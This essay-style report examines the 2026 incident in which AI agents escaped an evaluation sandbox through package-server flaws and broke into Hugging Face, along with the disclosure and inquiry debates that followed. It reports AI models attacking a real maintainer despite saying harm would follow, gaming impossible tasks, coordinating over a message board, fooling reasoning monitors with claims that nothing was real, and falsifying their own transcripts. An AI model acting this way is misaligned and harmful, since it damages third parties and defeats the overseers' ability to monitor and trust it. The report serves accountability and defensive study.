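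AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Then they either let the model continue, with a simulator answering its commands, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

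After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not described an attack as out of scope and said it would harm a real person. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. It usually stopped only when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. If a mistaken belief had caused the July attack, correcting that belief should have reduced the attacks, but the corrections had almost no effect on them.

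One objection is that these replays were simulations, and a model that continued may have correctly noticed that it could no longer hurt anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of the experiment because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the result. This objection is a weaker defence of Mythos 5, which had already attacked a real maintainer. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that he was simulated. For example, it often decided that he must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep.

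Six of the seven models in the experiment, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have behaved better partly because it suspected it was in an alignment test. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look worse than it is, because it may attack more freely if it thinks nobody can get hurt, or better than it is, because it may hold back if it thinks researchers are judging its conduct.

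Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model writes that it knows the situation isn't real. That seems right for deciding on precautions. Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while attacking real people, so the statement doesn't guarantee that a model would stop outside a simulation. It is less clear how to use such runs to estimate a rate, because nobody knows how many of the attacks would have happened if the model had been certain the targets were real.

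The same uncertainty affects the software that developers use to monitor their agents. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after a run. These monitors would have missed the PyPI attack because they treated Mythos 5's claim that nothing was real as true. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably detected this kind of behaviour.

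## Whether companies gain from reporting their own failures

A company that reports its own AI incident may be tempted to exaggerate its models' capabilities to attract customers and to play down its own mistakes to avoid lawsuits. OpenAI's July 21 post is a good place to look for both, because it was the company's first account of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI has since published enough information to check it.

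### What OpenAI wrote on July 21

OpenAI titled the post "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The title omits that one company's models had broken into the other's servers.

OpenAI set out most of the facts in a section of fifteen sentences. It admitted that its models had escaped through a zero-day and had broken into Hugging Face using stolen credentials. Few of these facts make the company look good, and later accounts confirmed most of them. But some of the wording is generous to OpenAI. It used the present tense when it wrote that its benchmarks "run in a highly isolated environment", although two paragraphs later it explained how the agents had escaped from that environment.

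The claims about capability come before and after that section. In the introduction, OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented" and "state-of-the-art", and said one of its aims was to "help calibrate on what models are now capable of". Near the end, it reproduced an AISI chart comparing leading models with openly downloadable ones on simulated networks. That chart is more trustworthy than one of OpenAI's own would be. But its results come from planned tests and don't help explain why OpenAI's sandbox failed or why the company took so long to notice.

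In the post, OpenAI also announced that it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives selected companies its models for cyber defence. It ended its own text by encouraging other defenders to apply and "experiment with these models now". A quotation from Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, follows. OpenAI did not apologise anywhere in the post.

The offers met a real need. *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face...* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with an American model, but the model's guardrails made it useless for this, so the company switched to the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Still, OpenAI could have invited applications in a separate announcement.

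### What the critics objected to

Security expert Marcus Hutchins thought OpenAI's post was publicity first and an apology second. He joked that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers would have written his press release, not marketers. He told Straight Arrow that the real story was recklessness. He thought OpenAI had weakened the models' guardrails, run them in a poor sandbox and monitored them too loosely to stop them in time. He was right at least about the monitoring, since OpenAI wasn't running its reasoning monitors on these tests.

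Heather Ceylan, chief information security officer at the software company Box, found the presentation "a little too clean" because both companies looked great. OpenAI could show off a frightening capability while appearing responsible, and Hugging Face could promote openness and become a prominent customer. Hugging Face CEO Delangue's quotation supports her reading, because a company that hosts openly downloadable models would want the "broad access to AI for every defender" that he called for. But on July 25 he called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

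Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, objected to talk of AI "going rogue" because it moves the blame from the company to the model. OpenAI didn't use the word "rogue" in the post, but his criticism fits its account. In the section on what happened, the models infer, search, exploit and go "to extreme lengths", while OpenAI's staff measure capabilities, discover the activity and help to investigate it, with no mention of any mistakes on their part.

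Saying that the models chose their own target may help OpenAI in court as well as in its marketing. Hutchins pointed out that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly, and OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face.

Other critics thought OpenAI had understated the incident's seriousness. Combs reports in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the post "a masterclass in branding and marketing" and mocked the word "partnership". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product eats through its container and spills into the neighbourhood. He argued that people would demand accountability rather than marvel at the chemical. He is right about accountability, but the neighbours would also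 want to know how corrosive the chemical is, just as companies that agents might attack need to know what the agents can do. A capability claim can therefore belong in an incident report, provided the company also explains how its containment failed.

### Why a stunt is unlikely

Some people dismissed the attack as a marketing stunt. Casey Newton, who wrote the Platformer column on the attack, called this "ridiculous" because OpenAI had lost control of its models, which had hacked one of its partners, and hadn't noticed for days. Weiß (2026), in *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* ("Of course it wasn't a PR stunt"), quotes a post by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles thought it obvious that "Our product sometimes goes out of control and commits multiple felonies" would be a bad sales pitch. Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, found no evidence that anyone had staged the attack,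 and noted news reports that it had alarmed OpenAI's safety teams.

The order of events is also evidence against the incident having been staged. Hugging Face published first and had independently found the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI could choose how to describe its role but probably couldn't have kept it secret for long.

Newton also considered a weaker version of the charge, that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' ability. He doubted that any benefit could outweigh the risk of a model that nobody can control. The failure has certainly had serious consequences for OpenAI, which paused some of its training and faced inquiries from state attorneys general. OpenAI wrote in August that the security work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", though that work was also a response to Astra's abilities.

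However, OpenAI would have suffered most of this harm whatever it wrote on July 21. The harm is a good reason to think that the company didn't want the attack to happen, but there is evidence that OpenAI used the attack for publicity once it had happened. On July 23, two weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the attack highlighted how good the company's models were at cybersecurity. At the same event he dodged questions about the incident because OpenAI was still investigating, Fortune reported.

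The security firm Kudelski Security took a similar middle position. It said the post read "more like a marketing document promoting a feature than an incident summary", but did not allege a stunt. It added that the lack of detail invited speculation, especially about a company that was losing money and facing stiff competition.

It is unclear whether the post won OpenAI any customers. The attack was also good publicity for openly downloadable models, which compete with OpenAI's. Within a week, Hugging Face's trouble with the American models had prompted Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools. Newton saw the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort.

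### Reasons to say too little

Liability is probably the strongest reason for a company to leave details out of an incident report, because an admission that staff ignored a warning can be used against it in a lawsuit. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, he called the hack "entirely foreseeable" (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). In August, OpenAI had blamed "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The difference matters because courts are generally more willing to hold a company responsible for harm it should have foreseen.

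Lawyers were part of OpenAI's response, and its technical report lists CrowdStrike among "third-party experts retained to assist counsel". Companies often hire investigators through their lawyers after a breach, partly because this can help keep the findings confidential if somebody sues. CrowdStrike may have learned things that outsiders will never see, though the arrangement doesn't show that OpenAI hid anything.

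Companies also want to protect trade secrets. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's technical report contains neither the prompt it gave the agents nor any code, while Hugging Face's slightly shorter report includes code and evidence from its systems. She also noted that OpenAI's report left out the agents' messages to one another, though OpenAI printed some in its summary post that day. Competitors could learn something from a prompt, but outsiders need it to judge how far the agents departed from their instructions. OpenAI did not answer Forlini's request for comment on the omission.

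A pending release gives a company another reason not to report a failure. OpenAI was preparing to sell Astra when it stated on July 28 that no upcoming model had helped to exploit Hugging Face. It did not disclose until August that a model from Astra's family had taken over one of OpenAI's own servers.

A company may be tempted both to exaggerate and to omit in the same report, describing its models' feats at length and its staff's mistakes briefly. OpenAI's technical report ends with a seven-page timeline of "key technical events", most of them timed to the minute. The timeline includes the alert of July 19, after which OpenAI stopped the tests. It omits the alert of June 27, after which staff let the test continue, and doesn't mention that a team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI discloses both in the main text, but only in a few sentences, and it doesn't explain why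 the on-call staff thought the June test could go on. The timeline describes how the agents forged a credential, but a reader who relied on it wouldn't learn that OpenAI had a chance to stop them two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face.

### Four questions to ask of a report

A company's report may make its models look more reliable than they are if it leaves out failed attempts and the total number of attempts. It may also make the company look more careful than it was if it omits missed warnings and embarrassing facts. Readers can look for both kinds of bias by checking whether the report includes these details.

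| Does OpenAI give... | Post of July 21 | Technical report of August 26 |
|---|---|---|
| A denominator? | No | Partly. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of agents it launched. |
| Missed warnings? | No | Yes, from late May, June 27 and July 5 |
| Failed attempts? | No | Some, such as three unsuccessful attempts to get back online on July 6, but no total |
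| Facts that embarrass it? | A few, mainly the escape itself and the filters it had switched off | Many, including the cheating it had rewarded in training |

The July post is weak, even for a preliminary account. A company that has only begun to investigate can still list what it doesn't know. Hugging Face partly did this on July 16, when it admitted it couldn't identify the attacker's model. OpenAI left outsiders to point out the gaps. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, posted a list of 13 areas to explore. He was later one of the three people who conducted METR's inquiry.

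The August report is much better, and its most damaging admissions make the rest more believable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the missed warnings in its headline, which was bad publicity for OpenAI. OpenAI also disclosed that agents had read 956 of its stored secrets. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that these included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. But a company can also admit to minor faults to distract from serious ones, so a reader should give more weight to admissions that could harm the company. The admission that cheating was rewarded is one of these, because it makes it harder for OpenAI to blame the models alone.

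Claims that favour the company need support from someone else. OpenAI maintained that its models had no malicious intent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Hugging Face was working with OpenAI by then, but as the victim it had little reason to excuse the attack. Readers had to turn to METR for the denominator.

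These questions don't help with incidents that a company keeps private. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 cases by the time of the lawsuit, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the claim. A loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack, and many of the cases may have been too minor to announce. According to Inc. Russia, California also says OpenAI privately notified dozens of organisations that its agents had got into their systems, so some of those affected knew even though the public did not. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and argues that every large developer faces these risks. If California's figures are right, the public has heard about roughly a third of the cases and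 doesn't know how OpenAI chose them.

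## How much technical detail to publish

Defenders need to know more than that an agent broke in to work out what to fix, but publishing the agent's code would let other people repeat the attack. A company can publish good evidence of a model's capabilities without publishing a method of attack, because most of the details that best establish those capabilities would not help an attacker.

### Who needs which details

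Defenders need to know whether they run the affected software, how to fix it and what traces an intruder would leave. Other laboratories need to know why the sandbox failed and which warnings staff missed. To judge the model's ability, evaluators need the prompt, the number of attempts, the computing budget and details of any human help. The public mostly needs to know what happened, whom it hurt and whether it could happen again. Skilled attackers can often rebuild an attack from a description, while unskilled ones need finished code.

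| Detail | Who needs it most | What an attacker gains | When to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | The public, other laboratories | Very little | At once |
| Affected product and versions | Its users | A place to look | With the fix, or earlier if attackers already use the flaw |
| Attack chain, or sequence of steps | Defenders, other laboratories | A plan, without the hardest parts | Once most users have the fix |
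| Working code | Defenders checking a fix | A finished tool | Late, if ever |
| Transcripts | Evaluators | Steps and code scattered through the text | To evaluators first, privately |
| Computing used and number of attempts | Evaluators | A rough idea of the cost | At once |

Transcripts are the hardest to handle because one passage can contain both the model's reasoning and a usable attack, so developers often redact them.

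OpenAI's technical report doesn't follow this order. It describes each step of the attack chain but leaves out the prompt and the number of agents launched, which would have helped evaluators more and attackers less.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) puts the computing time for the July attack at 3 million GPU hours (a GPU is the type of chip that runs most AI models). JFrog makes Artifactory, the package server that the agents escaped through. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the total is about $6 million, which is too much for most criminals but not for a government. However, JFrog doesn't say whether the figure covers every agent in the test or only those that took part in the attack, so a repeat might cost much less.

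### How coordinated disclosure works

Someone who finds a software flaw first confirms it, then privately sends the maker a technical description. The maker reproduces the problem, writes a fix and releases it with an advisory, a short public notice that lists the affected versions. The finder publishes the full details last, so that users have time to install the fix. If the maker doesn't release a fix by the deadline, the finder normally publishes anyway.

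Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for zero-days, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) set similar deadlines:

| | Google Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time to release a fix | 90 days | 90 days |
| Possible extension | 14 days | 14 days |
| If attackers already use the flaw | 7 days | 7 days for critical flaws, with a possible 7 more |
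| Wait between the fix and full details | 30 days | Usually 45 days |

Google's researchers used to let software makers set the schedule for fixing flaws. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed. By July 2025 the team had applied its 90-day deadline to 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them without a fix. It considers the pressure of a deadline necessary because attackers often find the same flaws independently.

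OpenAI sets no default deadline for disclosing software flaws. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) says this is because AI will find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix. An open-ended schedule is considerate to software makers, but when OpenAI's own agents have used a flaw to attack someone, it also gives OpenAI more control over when an embarrassing story comes out.

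Finders can also announce a flaw without describing it. Willis (2025), of Google Project Zero, introduced a trial in which the team announces each report within about a week. For example, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a flaw in Apple's "Image Frameworks", reported on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027. Willis pointed out that a fix for a component often has to pass through other companies' products and protects users only when they install it. Those companies learn from an early announcement that a fix is coming. The team thinks these announcements are of little use to attackers, since all complex software has flaws.

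### When an AI finds the flaws

AI can find flaws much faster than people can check them. While Anthropic staff were confirming and submitting the first flaw Claude had found in the Firefox browser, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. A researcher at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, encouraged the staff to send everything in bulk.

Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by November 2, 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, more than half of them without the firms' review, and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%. Anthropic describes human review as the bottleneck. Its policy is to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports.

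These numbers weaken the usual case for strict deadlines. Google Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers, who already have plenty of others. This is reasonable for 95 flaws out of 2,131, but if Anthropic published every flaw without a fix after 90 days, it could eventually release thousands. About three weeks after Anthropic launched its public dashboard, VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, noticed that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without publication. Another 168 would reach it within a month. Anthropic's policy allows exceptions, and holding back seems right if volunteer maintainers can't keep up. But if the finder often waives the deadline, a well-staffed company has less reason to fix flaws quickly.

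Secrecy also protects users less if anyone with a similar model can find the same flaw. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Coopersmith (2026) quotes another developer, Jeremy Stanley, who was tempted to treat every AI-found flaw as easy to rediscover and stop keeping such reports private. Coopersmith adds that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of important internet address software seem to agree. Tom's Hardware reports that the kernel project now tells people to treat AI-found flaws as public. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained that people keep reporting the same flaw to a private list because they can't see one another's reports.

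One recent case supports him. The Decoder reports that a researcher negotiated five days of secrecy so that the makers of Linux-based systems could prepare fixes for a flaw called Dirty Frag. Other people independently found and published the same type of flaw within hours, before any maker had a fix ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Holt (2026) objects that immediate publication hurts small projects. He argues that even if another person's AI could find the flaw, nobody may be looking for it. He doesn't expect 90 days' notice, but would like a few days. His argument is sound for obscure software, while Torvalds' is stronger for software that thousands of people scan. The difficulty of finding the flaw should also matter. A few weeks of secrecy will probably protect users if only a research prototype with an enormous computing budget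 could have found it, but if any subscriber could find it in an afternoon, secrecy mostly keeps defenders uninformed.

### What each Artifactory disclosure gained and risked

On July 6, OpenAI privately told JFrog about the flaw that agents had used in June to become administrators of the package server, so JFrog could begin a fix without alerting attackers. But from July 8, the agents used a separate, previously unknown flaw to get online. JFrog later praised OpenAI for running a "fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event, though at best that system had fixes for the flaws that OpenAI and JFrog knew about.

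JFrog's other customers had to wait longer for an explanation. Google and Anthropic shorten the deadline to seven days when attackers are already using a flaw, and OpenAI's agents had used this one against a real server. A seven-day deadline from July 6 would have fallen on July 13, but JFrog published its advisories on July 27. One of them matches OpenAI's description of the June flaw and lists an earlier fixed version than most of the others, so JFrog had probably already shipped that fix without telling customers why they needed it. Attackers might have found the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the software, while customers had no special reason to upgrade quickly.

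OpenAI announced on July 21 that the agents had escaped through a flaw in a third-party package server, but didn't name the product. Companies that relied on such servers to contain AI agents learned that agents could escape through them. Two days later, Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) advised them to treat package servers as part of their security boundary and to limit what dataset-processing software could reach. Companies could follow this advice without knowing the product's name. But the announcement still narrowed attackers' search, since few widely used products fit the description. Artifactory customers could have restricted access to their servers if they had known that the flaw was in Artifactory.

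OpenAI's decision to wait six or seven days for the fix before naming Artifactory was defensible. It had already revealed that the flaw could get an agent out of a sandbox, so adding the name would have given attackers a better target than usual. Project Zero's practice of naming products early suggests that OpenAI could have named Artifactory that day, but Project Zero's lists don't include what a flaw lets attackers do.

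JFrog named Artifactory on July 27, a day before OpenAI did. It had already protected customers who used its cloud service, and it told those running their own copies to upgrade. It published 13 advisories that day, and Willison found eight flaws credited to OpenAI staff in the notes for the fixed release. This let customers act, but it left anyone slow to upgrade more exposed. The credits were useful evidence of capability because JFrog had accepted the flaws as real. They don't show how many of the eight the agents used in the attack, since OpenAI's models found other flaws in Artifactory during the later review.

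Hugging Face published its forensic timeline at about the same time and included fragments of the attacker's code. The risk was smaller because Hugging Face runs its own service and could fix its flaws for everyone at once. Publishing the details also let Hugging Face make a more precise claim about capability, which was that a human could have found and used the same flaws and that the main difference was speed. OpenAI's July 21 post did not include enough detail for a reader to judge that.

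JFrog published 25 more advisories on August 12, four on August 25 and one on August 28. The last was for a flaw that could give an outsider administrator control under the default settings. That brought the total to 43 in about a month, compared with 20 on the same list between December 2021 and January 2026. Publicity may have prompted more people to examine Artifactory, though JFrog and OpenAI were also looking for flaws. The flaw announced on August 28 also affected the version released in July, so customers who had upgraded promptly had to upgrade again.

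OpenAI's technical report of August 26 described how some of the Artifactory flaws worked. OpenAI published it 30 days after JFrog's July advisories, the same length as Project Zero's waiting period. Under Anthropic's 45-day period, OpenAI would have waited until September 10.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguished several kinds, including data, idea and attention hazards. A weapon's blueprint is a data hazard because the details are dangerous. Knowing that such a weapon is possible is an idea hazard because it can guide people even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something already known. In the July case, working attack code would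 be a data hazard, the news that hundreds of agents had broken into a company was an idea hazard, and naming Artifactory drew attention to it.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked when publication helps attackers more than defenders. They thought it depends on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, and whether defenders have the resources to look for a solution. It also depends on whether an effective solution exists and how easily it can spread. Software flaws usually favour publication because a maker can write one fix and copy it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply adopting computer security's practices, since many possible misuses of AI have no such fix.

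Even for software, the argument depends on users installing the fix. Suppose half of the remaining unprotected users upgrade every 15 days. After 30 days, 25% are still exposed, and after 45 days 12.5% are, so Anthropic's longer wait halves the number of users at risk when the details come out. If half upgrade every 60 days instead, 71% are still exposed after 30 days and 59% after 45, so the extra wait helps much less. Large numbers of AI-found flaws could slow upgrading further. Anthropic noted that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual.

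Waiting to publish details also protects users only from attackers who need them. The Decoder reports that AI can turn a fix into a working attack in 30 minutes. Google Project Zero argues for publishing soon because attackers already study fixes to find the flaw, while defenders rarely have time to and ask for more information. If attackers can build an attack from a fix in half an hour, holding back the description for 45 days mostly hurts defenders. Holding back working code still seems worthwhile, because it stops people who can't or won't build the attack themselves.

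The most lasting hazard in the July reports may be the method of organising the agents. An attack on Artifactory becomes less useful as customers upgrade, but no fix will stop someone from running hundreds of agents that divide up work and share discoveries. Other laboratories need to know that this happened so that they can watch for it. Attackers would probably have thought of it anyway, so describing it in general terms adds little risk. Instructions for making such a group work well are riskier to publish, because many attackers could use them and defenders have no easy remedy.

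### Proving a capability without publishing the method

Anthropic claimed when it announced Mythos Preview that the model had found thousands of zero-days. It gave technical details for only some of the flaws that software makers had already fixed, so outsiders had to take the rest on trust. A cryptographic hash can reduce the trust required. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma in the document produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from it. Someone who finds a flaw can therefore publish the string now and the document later, and anyone can check that they match.

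According to its dashboard, Anthropic publishes such hashes for flaws found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models, including flaws without a fix. Its ledger had 7,349 entries on November 2. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each hash covers a document that names the project, describes the flaw and its location, gives the steps to reproduce it, and includes a hash of the example attack. Outsiders see only the main hash and a date until Anthropic sends the maintainer its report. Anthropic then adds severity ratings, and it publishes the project's name and the original document once the disclosure period ends.

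A hash proves that Anthropic had a particular document when the hash became public and hasn't changed it since. It doesn't prove that the flaw is real, or that each entry describes a different flaw. In November Anthropic lowered three of its published totals, mainly because many of its reported findings were duplicates. The hash also doesn't prove the date printed next to it, which Anthropic takes from its own records and acknowledges can be earlier than the hash. An outsider would need a saved copy of the ledger to prove when an entry appeared.

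A hash also can't show how the model found the flaw. A person could have done most of the work, or the model could have failed many times first. Anthropic could also publish hashes of many weak findings and publicise only the few good ones, but it keeps every hash on the ledger, so outsiders can count those it never reveals.

Independent confirmation is stronger evidence. The security firms reproduce flaws before confirming them, although Anthropic hires these firms. A maintainer who writes a fix has no similar reason to overstate the model's ability, and Anthropic considers the number of fixes a more reliable measure than the number of confirmed findings. To show how well a model can carry out a whole attack, a developer can let a government tester such as AISI run it on a simulated network and publish the success rate without the steps.

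Hashes could also help with incident reports. A company could publish a hash of its complete logs on the day it discovers an attack, then give the logs to an investigator later. The investigator could check that nobody had edited them in between, though not that the company had included every log.

### How publication spoils later tests

Publishing a test's tasks and solutions lets later models learn the answers during training, which researchers call contamination. To avoid this, OpenAI tested Astra on 20 newly public browser flaws.

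Fresh tests have their own drawbacks. With only 20 tasks, a model that solved 10 would have a 95% interval of roughly 27% to 73%, so the test can detect large improvements but not small ones. OpenAI will also need a new set of tasks, because the flaws are public and training data from late 2026 may include them.

Asking a model to find zero-days avoids the problem. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) explains that Anthropic first measured Mythos Preview's abilities this way. But the test is hard to repeat fairly, because once software makers fix the flaws, the next model is tested on different software. Outsiders also can't check the newest findings until the disclosure period ends.

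Publishing how a test works can also change how models behave in it. The ExploitGym paper did this when it misled the July agents about OpenAI's scorer. Outsiders need the paper to interpret the scores, so keeping it secret would have been a poor solution. OpenAI could instead have told the agents how it would score them. Some might then have submitted answers they hadn't earned, which would have spoiled a test result but given them no reason to break into another company.

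Incident reports can contaminate tests as well. Future models may learn from the July reports that testers plant decoys and study message boards. Developers can filter the reports out of training data, but news stories and discussions repeat the same facts, so testers will also have to keep changing their decoys. It makes sense to keep the exact prompts private while a test is in use and share them with evaluators in confidence. OpenAI has less reason to withhold the July prompt because ExploitGym's methods were already public.

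## What outside investigators could see and publish

The inquiry by METR and Redwood is the main outside check on OpenAI's account of the July attack. The investigators read the agents' recorded reasoning and contradicted OpenAI about the motive. But OpenAI limited the questions, supplied the data and could remove anything non-public from the report.

### The terms

In late July, OpenAI had yet to answer many of the questions outsiders were asking. Greenblatt asked in his list whether the two models had colluded, and the security company Penligent published a table of eight things that OpenAI had not disclosed, Fortune reported. On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let three people look for some of the answers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt, on contract from Redwood.

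The outside investigators were supposed to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They could study the agents' logs only in the offices, where they stayed until 10 each night, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

METR took no fee, which is its standard policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate. It used the models for the investigation, so the free access was more like borrowed equipment than pay. But the arrangement let OpenAI control how fast the team could work by limiting its tokens per minute. At METR's request, OpenAI raised the limit from 40 million to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third.

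The agreement listed seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the ExploitGym benchmark contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. It was fair, since impossible tasks did push agents towards cheating, but it also gave readers a reason to put some of the blame on the test's designers.

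### What the inquiry left out

OpenAI limited the inquiry to June 26 through July 13, and almost all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The agreement excluded every question beyond the seven, including several that matter for judging the models:

| Left out | What this left open |
|---|---|
| Whether the attack was part of a wider pattern | Propensity: how often the models do such things outside ExploitGym |
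| Whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances | Propensity: how much harm they would accept to reach a goal |
| How training produced the behaviour, and how to correct it | Propensity: whether other models with similar training would do the same |
| How well the safeguards worked | Capability: how much of the success came from skill and how much from weak defences |
| The extent of the break-in, and any unrelated targets | Capability: how many different systems the agents could break into |
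| The attack on OpenAI's own systems after July 13 | Capability: what agents can do to the company that runs them |
| OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes | Both: whether a similar group could do it again |

OpenAI's Critical threshold requires zero-day attacks on "many" systems. METR could not help settle whether the July agents came close to that threshold, because it was not allowed to assess whether they had used the message board to attack anyone else.

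OpenAI answered some of the excluded questions itself, for example by disclosing that training had rewarded cheating. OpenAI had seen several drafts of METR's report, but METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and the agreement did not cover confirming its contents. This may be why the two organisations published different accounts of the motive on the same day.

METR studied only agents that had used the message board, so its report contains almost no information about the tens of thousands that never found it. Some of those must also have had impossible tasks. The models' propensity to cheat would look much lower than it does on the board if most of them gave up and admitted failure, and worse if most of them cheated alone.

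### What OpenAI removed

METR's private report to OpenAI included more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. A paraphrase conveys the gist, but readers can't check whether METR understood the original. The agents wrote in a private jargon, and METR marks some passages that it was unsure how to interpret. It is hard to see what a competitor would learn from 100 short excerpts that it couldn't learn from 30, though it might learn something from a large collection of raw reasoning.

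OpenAI also removed figures from METR's description of the number of agents it had launched and the size of their budgets. It removed part of one agent's name too, probably because it included the size of that agent's budget. Outsiders would need these numbers to calculate a rate from the 700 attackers or estimate the cost of a repeat. OpenAI has a plausible reason to keep budgets secret, since competitors could learn from them how it runs its experiments. The case for hiding the number of agents is weaker, because the public already knows there were at least tens of thousands.

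Another cut removed some context about how OpenAI had trained and used the research prototype. Without that context, other developers can't easily tell how closely their own models resemble the one that led the attack.

METR states at the top of the report that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed "no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The two organisations had tried to agree on how to describe each redaction. If OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important and the two hadn't agreed on a description, METR would have used the statement to warn readers that something was missing, even though it couldn't say what.

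This guarantee is useful but narrow. METR decided what was important, judging it only by its relevance to METR's own conclusions on the seven questions. The guarantee also doesn't cover material that OpenAI never supplied. METR saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the package server on July 6, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that METR had missed no critical steps between June 26 and that date. OpenAI also assured METR that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed nothing to suggest otherwise.

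OpenAI influenced the text through comments on several drafts as well as through redactions. In response to the comments, METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. Readers can't see the earlier drafts, so they can't judge how much those changes softened the report.

### How more data changed the findings

On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. It had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in. Transcripts chosen this way can show how the attack happened, but not what share of agents took part, because they leave out most of the agents that didn't. The full contents of the message board arrived late on the last day of the visit.

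METR submitted a draft on August 1 and two days later proposed a broader set of data. It offered to go ahead without the extra material if it could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose that option, saying that collecting everything would take substantial time.

On the second visit, the team tested how much was missing from the transcripts. It took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team traced only three of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. By then, METR had already submitted a much longer draft based on the incomplete transcripts.

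OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had interacted with the board. Some were already in the first collection, so the total came to about 1,300. When METR repeated its test, it matched 93 of 100 messages to the exact actions that produced them and six more to a likely author.

The larger collection changed the investigators' account of events as well as their figures. They had thought that "PHASEONE", which kept appearing on the board, meant a phase of some project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually referring to the agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments. They also discovered that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. Cotra told The Indian Express that the team's view "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that the team did not understand the complex way the agents had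 organised themselves until the last day.

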